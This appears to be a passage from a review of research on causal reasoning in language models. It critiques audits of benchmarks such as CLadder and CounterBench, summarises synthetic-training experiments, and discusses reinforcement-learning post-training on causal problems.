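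In that study, nine benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2, the threshold for a detectable pattern. Clarke and colleagues describe CLadder as among the least exploitable benchmarks in the study. The 87% accuracy of their own forest corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74, if chance is 50%. The two results are compatible because the methods used different features. A word count can record that "42%" appears in a question, but not whether it is larger than the next number.

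Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a benchmark can contain a shortcut that language models don't use. Models may do better on predictable questions simply because those questions are easier, so researchers have to alter the questions to find out whether models are using the shortcut.

### Scores the shortcuts don't explain

Whether a model could have learned CLadder's patterns depends on its training text. Copies of the public question sets are widespread online, and Clarke and colleagues think recent models were probably trained on some of them. They cite a report by Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to.

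The audit's results by question type don't fit well with the idea that learned patterns explain the high scores. If patterns explained the scores, models should do best on the question types where the patterns are most reliable.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
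| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Marginal | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
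| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The clearest case is deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest does no better than guessing but both reasoning models get more than 93% right. The forest's features therefore contain no usable pattern. The questions are like small logic puzzles. In one, blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the model must decide whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. A subtler pattern might still exist, since a random forest with a short list of features can't find everything.

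Collider-bias questions are also evidence against the audit's explanation. They have the simplest pattern in the benchmark, and a model trained on even a few dozen of them could have learned it. But GPT-5.6 Sol gets only 70% of them right with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 gets 59%.

On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, comparing two numbers would give about 99% accuracy, but all three reasoning models score between 88% and 89%, so they must be doing something else on at least a tenth of these questions. Their scores are so similar that they might all disagree with the stored answers on the same questions, which would be worth checking.

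On questions about average treatment effects, the forest gets about 38 of the 1,200 wrong and GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets about 5 wrong. GPT-5.5 must therefore have correctly answered at least 33 of the questions the forest missed.

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also scores about the same on old and new questions, between 94% and 95% on the new ones and on each of CLadder's four public sets. In the public "easy" set, each effect runs in the direction the story suggests, and in the "hard" set the directions are reversed. A model that had memorized the direction each story suggests would do well on the easy set and badly on the hard one.

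### Questions with parts missing

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal reasoner should need: the description of the causal graph, the background statement or both. This lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the models weren't using the graph.

But removing the graph should change a model's answer only if the graph had led it away from a reasonable guess. Suppose a question states that 30% of people recover without a drug and 60% with it, and asks whether the drug raises the chance of recovery. Without a graph, yes is a sensible guess, and in CLadder it will nearly always be correct. Familiar variable names also hint at the missing arrows. So do the probabilities, because recovery rates listed by both severity and treatment suggest that both affect recovery. A model that uses the graph when it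 is available and guesses sensibly otherwise would lose very little accuracy, as would a model that never uses the graph, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

In a harsher version, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Nobody can calculate the answer in these cases, so the researchers expected accuracy to fall to 50%. The models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above that.

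Again, a good reasoner might do the same. Suppose a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one should guess that it is the larger if it is above one half. This strategy is right 75% of the time, or 25 points above chance. With all the numbers removed, a model can still use the variable names or the fixed wording of the collider questions. These results show that CLadder's answers are partly predictable without the calculation, but they don't show how a model answers when it has all the information.

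In one experiment, researchers removed one token at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2, with 100 runs for each change. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question with different names correctly in only 8% of runs, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%.

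This shows that some of GPT-5.2's answers are very fragile. However, the examples are marginal questions, which are about association and require averaging rather than causal reasoning. For example, if half of patients are treated, and 50% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients recover, the overall recovery rate is 60%. GPT-5.2 gets 75% of marginal questions right when it answers directly and 99% when it reasons first. The fragile answers were apparently direct ones, so the result may not apply to a model that writes out the average.

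### Near-chance scores on CounterBench

Models that had learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues used *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), which has 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactual questions about invented events. Half the correct answers are yes. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through further events to Wrox. The model must decide whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox. In one wrong answer printed in the paper, the absence of Druk prevents Plog. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

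In the audit, OpenAI's models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 got 51.9% when answering directly and 50.3% with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues conclude that high scores on CLadder don't generalize.

CounterBench's published results make that conclusion doubtful. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a standard prompt, close to the audit's 52.2%. It scored 75.8% with a prompt that led it through the steps of the problem, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure. With the same three prompts, DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%, 74.2% and 91.8%. Models from 2024 could therefore solve most of these questions if they wrote out the steps.

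The audit's prompt asked for a one-word answer, which could explain the low scores of models that answered directly. It explains the reasoning models' scores less well, because they can work through a problem before answering. GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are similarly worded puzzles of the same kind, so its 50.3% here is suspicious. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of their five categories and so scored exactly 50% on them. GPT-5.5 may have done something similar, or the scoring program may have misread its outputs. Someone should check the individual answers before relying on this result.

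The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench. It can't follow a chain of causes, so CounterBench must also contain cues that give away the answers. One possible cue is the wording of the rules. If every rule has one event causing another, or two events together causing a third, then removing an event upstream of the outcome always removes the outcome, and the answer is no. A yes generally requires a "not" or an "or" somewhere in the rules, and one of the forest's features is whether "or" appears. Whatever the cues are, CounterBench is not a clean control for shortcuts in CLadder.

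The same results also weaken the case that frontier models learned CLadder's patterns. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, all four open models improved on CounterBench:

| Model | Before training on CLadder | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 50.4% | 71.5% |

Frontier models that had learned the same patterns should have shown some of this improvement. If their CounterBench scores are valid, the frontier models look like models that never trained on CLadder. Otherwise, the audit provides no evidence that CLadder performance fails to generalize.

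### Answering questions about actions as if they were about association

Chang and Geng study a different failure, which they call rung collapse. A model makes this error when it answers a question from one of Pearl's levels with reasoning from a lower level. In the severity example, it would answer that treating everyone does not raise recovery, because recovery is 50% among the treated and 70% among the untreated.

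The CausalT5K benchmark tests for this with 5,147 realistic cases in ten domains. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), 40 domain experts helped develop it. Chang and Geng used 1,360 scenarios about actions, in which the answer suggested by association is deliberately wrong. This avoids CLadder's main flaw, which is that models can find the answer by comparing two numbers.

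Better models made fewer errors on these scenarios. The collapse rate was 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.9%. These results are evidence against the decline claim, though they compare models from different years rather than different sizes within one family.

The rates are less precise than they look. "Collapse" is essentially the share of wrong answers, whatever caused them. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 15.1% in the main experiment but only 3.8% in a later run with updated prompts, so wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Some of the official answers are also debatable. All six models agreed that printing money to pay war reparations caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. The benchmark marks this as wrong because nobody observed what would have happened under other policies. Hardly any claim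 about the causes of a historical event would meet that standard. Chang and Geng flag three other cases for review and consider it plausible that 1% to 2% of the official answers are wrong, which is large compared with GPT-5.2's rate of 3.7%.

They also gave five models 500 CLadder questions about interventions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, counted as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% | 47.6% |
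| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 31.1% |

GPT-5.4-nano scored lower than the much older GPT-3.5, but this is not good evidence that causal ability fell between the two models. The difference is seven questions out of 500, or 1.4 percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of more than four points. Both models are close to guessing. The prompt also asked for yes or no before the explanation, so any reasoning in the explanation could not affect the answer. The result therefore gives little support to Chang and Geng's suggestion that training the small model to imitate a larger one made it faster but weakened its causal reasoning.

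Collapse to association is also a doubtful explanation for wrong answers on CLadder. A model that collapsed in this way would still answer most of the benchmark's questions about average treatment effects correctly. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, the 2023 GPT-4 got 98.5% of the average-treatment-effect questions right but only 37.8% of the 74 backdoor-adjustment questions. An average score on "intervention" questions therefore depends heavily on how many of each type it includes.

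### What a sound test would need

Most importantly, a sound test needs questions in which only the causal structure determines the answer. The table of 1,000 patients can be used for two such questions, one in which Z is severity and one in which Z is high blood pressure caused by the treatment. The numbers are identical, but the treatment helps in the first case and harms in the second. If both versions use neutral names and the same wording, a random forest given only numbers and keywords would score 50% on such pairs, and so would any model without the description of the graph. If a model scored much higher without that description, the questions would have to contain another clue to the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that psychologists routinely balance their materials in this way, while designers of AI benchmarks have only recently begun to.

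A test should also accept "the information given does not determine the answer" as a response. If a model must answer yes or no when the graph or the numbers are missing, it can only guess, and a correct guess can be mistaken for knowledge. *CausalT5k* (2026) counts refusal as correct in some cases and has the model identify the missing information. A model could score well on those cases by always refusing, so a test also needs cases where the evidence is sufficient.

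Clarke and colleagues suggest either building generators that are faithful to real systems, which they doubt is possible, or keeping the generator and its questions private. Secrecy would stop models from learning a generator's habits during training, but it wouldn't be enough for CLadder, because comparing two probabilities is an obvious guess even for a model that has never seen the benchmark. They also suggest training a simple model on the public questions and reporting its score next to the language models' scores, which takes little effort and should be routine. Researchers should also report the reasoning setting and the number of yes and no answers, which would have made the CounterBench results much easier to interpret.

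Another option is to drop yes-or-no answers, so that a model can't get half marks by guessing. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks open-ended counterfactual questions and grades both the causal structure of the response and how much of the expected content it covers. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six recent models, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. However, grading open-ended answers requires judgment, and real-world scenarios bring back the mixture of recall and inference that CLadder's formal questions were supposed to avoid.

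## Controlled training on data with known causes

Commercial language models differ in size, training text and post-training all at once, so some researchers invent causal graphs, turn them into text and train a network on that text. They then know exactly what the network was trained on. Most of these networks are tiny and their training data is very unlike web text, but such experiments can show what a network learns from a particular kind of data.

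### Rules learned from short chains

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder-only network with 67 million parameters on about 175,000 short exercises. A typical one is "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? Yes." The network started with random parameters and had a vocabulary of 69 symbols, so it had no stored facts to recall. Training scored only its final yes or no.

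The rule in that exercise is transitivity, which doesn't hold in every causal system because two effects can cancel out. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore assume that one variable has no effect on another only when the arrows in the causal graph imply it.

They trained a separate network on a harder rule, d-separation, which uses a causal graph to tell whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known. They must be if the known variables block every path between them. There are two ways to block a path:

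- The path contains a chain (→ A →) or a fork (← A →), and A is known.
- The path contains a collider (→ A ←), and neither A nor any effect of A is known.

In the earlier car example, the flat battery and the empty tank are d-separated until someone learns that the car won't start.

All the training graphs were chains of three to six variables. One training set for transitivity had only forward chains, in which each variable causes the next one mentioned. Another set, about the same size, mixed 132,000 forward chains with 42,000 in which some arrows were randomly flipped, as in "A causes B. C causes B." The table shows accuracy on new chains, most of them longer than any in training. Guessing would score 50%.

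| Model | Forward, 7 variables | Forward, 15 | Some flipped, 7 | Some flipped, 15 | All reversed, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67M, trained on forward chains | 99% | 87% | 61% | 53% | 13% |
| 67M, trained on the mixture | 98% | 66% | 93% | 73% | 91% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 81% | 78% | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemini Pro | 63% | 61% | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 89% | 98% | 86% | 92% |

The network trained on the mixture roughly matches GPT-4 on chains of seven variables, but at 15 variables it beats only Gemini Pro. The larger models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer yes or no immediately, without worked examples. The comparison shows that a small network can learn a narrow rule from the right training examples, but it didn't include current models or models that reason before answering.

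The two small networks are more informative about data breadth. Broader training lowered accuracy on forward chains of 15 variables from 87% to 66%, but the narrowly trained network's 13% on reversed chains suggests that it got its higher score by relying on word order. In a forward chain, whichever variable comes first in the text is always the cause, so a network can answer every question from word order. In a reversed chain such as "B causes A. C causes B.", that shortcut gives the wrong answer about A and C. Relying on it would therefore push accuracy on reversed chains far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

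The training data must have included some fully reversed chains, although Vashishtha and colleagues describe them as absent, because random flipping sometimes reverses every arrow. They counted about 12,000 such chains in a similar training set. The 91% score therefore partly reflects performance on a kind of chain that appeared in training.

The learned rule was also fragile in ways that a general rule wouldn't be. The researchers tried several ways of encoding each symbol's position in the text. The method that gave the best results on branching graphs scored only about 50% when variable names had eight to ten characters instead of one to three, even with three variables. Without position information, the network had no trouble with longer names on short chains but did slightly worse on branching graphs.

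On d-separation, the best small network scored 70% on branching graphs with five variables, compared with 53% for GPT-4. At 12 variables, none of the small networks scored above 56%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, started near 50% and gained much more from the same exercises, reaching 80% at five variables and 67% at 12. Its larger gain could be due to its size or its earlier training.

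The exercises also seemed to help Llama on two outside tests. On Corr2Cause, where models infer causes from a list of correlations, training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. But training on d-separation, the rule that links correlations to causal graphs, raised it only to 0.20, so it is unclear what the model learned. The published figures also imply that the correct answer is "no" about 85% of the time. Always answering "no" would therefore be right more often than any of these models, though its F1 score would be zero. On d-separation questions from the CLEAR benchmark, Llama improved from 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple choice. These four scores are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each set had about 30 questions and that the yes-or-no gain was three questions.

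### Word order as a shortcut in larger models

Models with much broader training can use the same shortcut. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on statements about 100 invented events, identified only by number. A causal graph determined which events caused which, but the training text described only how they were related in time, in space or counterfactually. The researchers then asked the model about causes.

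One version of the training text always mentioned the earlier event first, as in "event 3 preceded event 8". For pairs in which the earlier event was the cause, the model chose the right link 93% of the time when the option was worded "event 3 causes event 8", but only 2% of the time when it was worded "event 8 is caused by event 3". When the training text instead used "event 8 followed event 3", the model was right 0% of the time with the first wording and 100% with the second. It had learned the order of the event numbers in a sentence rather than the order of the events in time.

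Rewording even a tenth of the training statements to vary the order made the model rely less on this shortcut. It then made the more human mistake of concluding that earlier events cause later ones (the post hoc fallacy), although "event 3 preceded event 8" is not evidence that event 3 caused event 8. However, the model correctly inferred that a later event can't cause an earlier one.

Counterfactual statements should have been more useful, because if event 8 would not have happened without event 3, then event 3 was a cause of it. But the model had trouble drawing that conclusion, and Joshi and colleagues found no improvement with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. However, the statements were in the training data, not in the prompt, so the model had to learn a fact in one form and retrieve it in another. This is known to be difficult for language models even when the facts aren't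 causal. A model might do much better with the statements in the prompt.

### Counterfactuals from records of experiments

Next-word prediction can teach counterfactual reasoning, despite the failure with counterfactual statements. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) taught a small transformer to reason counterfactually by training it on worked answers and records of experiments.

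They generated every structural causal model of a simple type. Each model has four variables in a fixed order, and each variable is the sum of a constant, some multiple of each earlier variable, and a little random noise. The four constants and six multiples can each be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 models. Each model has a four-letter name.

One kind of text gives a model's name, up to two interventions and the resulting values. The other kind gives the name, some observations, sometimes an intervention, and the correct counterfactual answer, which can be computed with Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction. For example, if a model's rule is V2 = V1 + 1 + noise and the observed values are V1 = 2 and V2 = 3.1, the noise must have been 0.1, so V2 would have been 1.1 if V1 had been 0.

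For 1,000 of the models, the training text contained records of experiments but no counterfactual answers. The transformer answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other models. A baseline that always gave the average answer was off by 2.237. The transformer can't have memorized these answers, so it must have worked out each model's rules from the experimental records and combined them with a method of calculation learned from the other 58,049 models.

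Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the rules inside the network. A simple classifier could identify many of the constants and multiples from the network's internal activity more often than chance, and some of them almost perfectly. In the example they show, they altered that activity until the classifier classified one multiple as 1 instead of 0. The network's predictions changed to match the new value, which is evidence that the network was using this information.

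This result is direct evidence against the view that predicting text can teach only association. It doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data included interventions and every model belonged to one narrow family. The result also required training data that described causes more regularly than ordinary text ever does. The network received about 3,000 experimental records for each of the 1,000 models, and correct counterfactual answers for tens of thousands of similar models.

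### Learning to experiment by imitation

In that study, the training data described every causal model the network was asked about. But doctors and engineers often have to find out how a system works when nobody has described it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a network can learn to do this purely by imitating an expert, without acting during training.

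Their argument supposes that the training data show an expert dealing with many different systems. In each system, the expert sets each variable in turn, watches what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A network can easily copy the experimenting because it follows a fixed routine. Once the network has carried out that routine on a new system, it has the information it needs about what affects what. It must then generalize from how the expert used such results, and nothing about passive training rules that out.

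The researchers tested this with systems of five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. The agent, a transformer, had five steps to experiment and then had to make a given variable as large as possible. D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but in testing E's strongest influences ran through D. An agent that had only learned which variables usually matter would ignore D. This agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or picking the variable most correlated with the goal.

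The agent still needs to act during the test. It can't have learned the new graph in training, because that graph didn't exist until the episode began. Only watching the variables isn't enough either, because a confounder could make D and E rise together even if D had no effect on E. The agent can find out whether D affects E by setting D and seeing whether E changes. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the experiments with observation in both training and testing. The agents did much worse, though still better than agents with no information about the new graph.

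These results depend on the difference between passive and observational data. The agent learned passively, but its data recorded interventions, as a language model's training text does when it describes experiments.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. In their game, the player wins by choosing the object that is unique in one feature (color, shape or texture), but isn't told which feature matters. The player can first alter objects to find out. The prompt contained four complete games in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, and the test was a game in which the third mattered. Chinchilla could solve the new game only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

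Explanations helped the smaller agents too. In one experiment, the winning object in training was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each feature, and explanations mentioning color or texture had the corresponding effect. This is a reason to expect models to learn more about causes from text than from bare records, since people who write about events often explain them.

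### Variety and new combinations

Lampinen and colleagues varied the number of different graphs in training while keeping the network the same size. With 1,277 graphs, the agent handled the new link between D and E well. With 428 it did worse, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorizing the training graphs. This supports the idea that data breadth helps causal learning. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers reduced the number of graphs by forbidding more kinds of link, which also left bigger gaps in the training data.

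In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained transformers on artificial data and similarly found that the variety of the data was one of the main influences on how well the networks answered counterfactual questions about examples in the prompt.

However, variety of one kind in training doesn't guarantee success on another kind. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, fine-tunes existing language models on text about an invented world. The world has a known causal graph, and a logical rule determines whether each variable is true or false. The models learn about it from descriptions of what happened, much as they learned about the real world in their original training. The benchmark then tests them on simple prediction, questions about association, and questions about intervention.

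Models learned the individual rules. They also handled changes in how common some events were, as long as the training text included a few examples from the changed conditions. They had trouble linking rules into new chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they learned from one kind of task to another.

Suppose smoke sets off an alarm and the alarm starts a sprinkler. A model that fails to link these rules might predict the alarm from the smoke and the sprinkler from the alarm, yet fail when asked whether smoke would start the sprinkler. The conclusion drawn from the benchmark is that the models store local pieces of causal information without an accurate model of the whole.

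The 67-million-parameter network linked rules in chains longer than those it was trained on, but its exercises stated every causal link in the question and gave thousands of examples of combining them. In the ICLR benchmark, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the model has to recover the rules from its parameters before combining them. Both studies suggest that language models are much worse at reasoning over causal relations learned in training than over relations stated in the prompt.

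### When observations and experiments disagree

People often have both kinds of evidence. A doctor may have confounded hospital records in which a treatment looks harmful, as in the severity example, and a few results from a trial in which it helped. The trial should count for more when the question is what the treatment does. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether small transformers learn to weigh evidence this way.

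Xun built artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables in which a hidden confounder Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. In the observed data, high values of X therefore go with low values of Y. In one of these worlds, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, while the true effect of X on Y was about +0.53.

Each test question gives the network several records from such a world and asks what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. Xun repeated this for five values of X and fitted a line to the answers. An upward slope is correct and a downward slope is reversed. A slope between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as flat, meaning the network's answer hardly depends on X.

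The first experiment tested whether a network reasons better about interventions when more of its training data come from interventions. Xun trained networks with 25.7 million parameters and raised the interventional share of their training examples from 0% to 100% in six steps. The records in the prompts were all observational. With no interventional training, the network got the direction right in 50% of the worlds, mostly by luck, as its slopes were small. With any interventional training, it got the direction right in 20% to 40% of them. The average slope more than doubled in size, from 0.169 to 0.384, but was still in the wrong direction. The network had learned from interventions how strongly to respond, but it took the direction from the records in the prompt.

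This result is weaker than it seems. The hierarchy theorem implies that confounded observations don't determine the effect without further assumptions, so when a prompt contained nothing else, reasoning about the records could not have given the answer. Copying the correlation was also reasonable, since it usually worked in the training worlds, where most variables weren't confounded.

The next experiment is fairer because some prompts did contain the answer. Xun trained every network only on interventional questions and varied the records that came with them. Each network had the same kind of prompt in training and testing, and all of them were given the same 50 worlds.

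| Parameters | Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7 million | Observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| 25.7 million | Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| 25.7 million | Experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.93 billion | Observations and experiments | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 0.93 billion | Experiments | 14 | 33 | 3 |

With experimental records alone, the small network was right in 41 worlds and reversed the direction in four. Noise in the records could explain those four reversals, since a perfect line-fitter would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. When Xun added observations, the network was right in 18 worlds and reversed the direction in 19.

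A shortage of experimental evidence does not appear to explain the errors on mixed prompts, which had four observations and two experimental records. Giving the network four experimental records instead of two produced the same counts. Removing observations did help. In a test with four experimental records and a varying number of observations, the network trained on mixed prompts was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. Reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11. This network had learned to use experiments, but additional observations in the prompt often stopped it from doing so.

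Some of the 41 correct answers may reflect a tendency to answer "up". The true effect was positive in all 50 worlds, as it was in training, so a network that always answered "up" would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun also tested the networks on causal models taken from CLadder, including 27 in which the effect was negative. The network trained on experiments got the direction wrong in 24 of those 27, and the one trained on mixed prompts got it wrong in 25.

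Xun then retrained the networks on worlds in which the effect was randomly positive or negative. On worlds like those in training, the network with experimental records produced slopes that averaged 0.74 of the true value, up from 0.18, so it had learned to infer the effect's direction from the evidence. With mixed prompts, the average was −0.06, which means the network made almost no use of the experiments. On the CLadder models, both networks still tended to answer "up" after this training.

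### The same training at 36 times the size

The last two rows of Xun's table seem to support the decline claim. Correct answers with experimental records fell from 41 to 14 when the number of parameters increased 36-fold and the data stayed the same. The training procedure, rather than scale, may have caused this drop.

Both sizes trained for 20,000 steps, which was enough for the small network to learn the task but may not have been enough for the large one. Xun also halved the learning rate for the large network, so each step made smaller adjustments. Large networks often need a lower rate, but with a fixed number of steps it can leave training unfinished. The errors are consistent with this, since the large network reversed the direction in only three worlds and gave flat answers in 33, as one would expect if it had only begun to learn how X affects Y. Xun leaves open whether the short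 training, the other settings or something else caused the drop.

The large network's worse results could be attributed to its size only if it still trailed after both networks had trained until they stopped improving, each with its best learning rate. Xun did not run this test, and reports only one large network for each kind of prompt. Longer training might not help in every condition. When the prompts contained only observations, the small network used its interventional training better after 2,000 steps than after 20,000, because it relied increasingly on copying the correlation.

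The harmful effect of mixed prompts, which add misleading observations to the experimental records, is better established. The larger network gave usable answers for only 44 of the 50 worlds with mixed prompts and reversed the direction in 14 of those (32%), compared with 6% with experimental records alone. The figures for the small networks were 38% and 8%. Only 6 of the larger network's 14 reversals were in worlds where the small network had also reversed the direction. That is about as many as chance would produce, so the two sizes don't seem to share a fixed set of hard cases.

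## Dedicated causal post-training at different model sizes

Most of the networks in those experiments learned only from artificial data. Post-training instead starts with a language model that can already read, do arithmetic and often reason step by step, and trains it further on causal problems. Researchers have tried this on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their results bear on whether such training is a better use of a budget than a larger model, and whether it damages other abilities.

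### Imitating solutions and finding them

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate solutions or answers it is given, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from its own attempts.

The most common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each question. Suppose the question is how much treating everyone would raise the chance of recovery in the severity example, where the correct answer is 0.10. A program gives each solution a reward, say 1 if the final answer is 0.10 and 0 otherwise, and then subtracts the group's average reward. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

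Training on generated causal problems takes little human effort because nobody has to write out the solutions. But if all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model can't learn which one was closest. A lucky guess also gets the same score as a correct derivation. Both problems are worst for small models.

### A 14-billion-parameter model trained on seven quantities

Chen and colleagues built a training set called CauGym and used it mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was already a reasoning model. Each question describes a causal graph, lists some probabilities and asks for a number to four decimal places, usually with a yes or no. The questions cover seven quantities. Four of them also appear in CLadder: the average treatment effect, the effect of treatment on the treated, and the natural direct and indirect effects. The other three are:

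- The controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a treatment when the variables between it and the outcome stay at stated values.
- The probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone who was treated and recovered would not have recovered without the treatment.
- The probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that someone who was untreated and did not recover would have recovered with the treatment.

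For the last two, CauGym asks only for lower or upper bounds, like the 1/7 and 4/7 for the untreated severe patient.

During a warm-up, the model imitated a small number of worked solutions written by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It then trained with GRPO for three passes over 3,500 questions. The table gives accuracy on CaLM, the large causal benchmark whose construction method CauGym copies.

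| Quantity | Untrained 14B | After warm-up | After GRPO | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 59.4% | 63.4% | 99.0% | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| Controlled direct effect | 36.4% | 55.0% | 99.4% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 21.0% | 15.6% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Natural direct effect | 44.2% | 29.4% | 94.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Natural indirect effect | 21.2% | 43.4% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 45.0% |
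| Probability of necessity | 1.4% | 78.8% | 92.8% | 45.0% | 78.0% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 6.6% | 71.4% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 27.2% | 51.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with four other ways of continuing training after the warm-up. PPO reached 92.1%. Like GRPO, it learns from the model's own fresh attempts, but it uses a second network to predict the expected reward. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,500 worked solutions reached 70.2%. KTO and DPO, which learn from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions, reached 57.4% and 52.4%.

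### What the 93.5% measures

The training questions are constructed in the same way as the benchmark's, so a high score could reflect familiarity with one question generator. Clarke and colleagues found that even a random forest does well on CLadder after training on the generator's output. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause did well on similar questions but failed when the variables were relabelled.

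CauGym's answers are harder to guess than CLadder's because they are numbers. In one printed question, talent confounds the effect of market demand on stress. Among people with little talent, the chance of low stress is 0.7671 when demand is low and 0.8770 when it is high. Comparing these figures gives the direction of the effect, as it would in CLadder. But calculating its size, −0.1250, also requires the corresponding figures for talented people and an average weighted by how common talent is. The trained model evidently learned to do calculations like this one.

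The comparison with larger models is much weaker, because those models weren't trained on the benchmark's conventions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B averages 5.9% and scores zero on four of the seven quantities. A model of that size can multiply and subtract, so its answers were probably in the wrong form or cut off. The 14B model seems to have had a similar problem before its warm-up. Its score for the probability of necessity rose from 1.4% to 78.8% during the warm-up, and the two probabilities of necessity and sufficiency account for 85% of the warm-up's gain.

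Some of the later gain may also have little to do with causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues classified the errors the model made after its warm-up, and their figures imply that about 27% of its outputs on CaLM were wrong because it repeated itself or went off topic. GRPO eliminated those errors, which could account for well over half of the 42.5 points it added, though the model might have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

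One type of question appears to have its yes and no answers reversed. In the printed example about the effect of treatment on the treated, a variable called "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question is whether, in the low-congestion cases, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the stored answer is yes because the solution subtracts the hypothetical rate from the actual one and gets a positive number.

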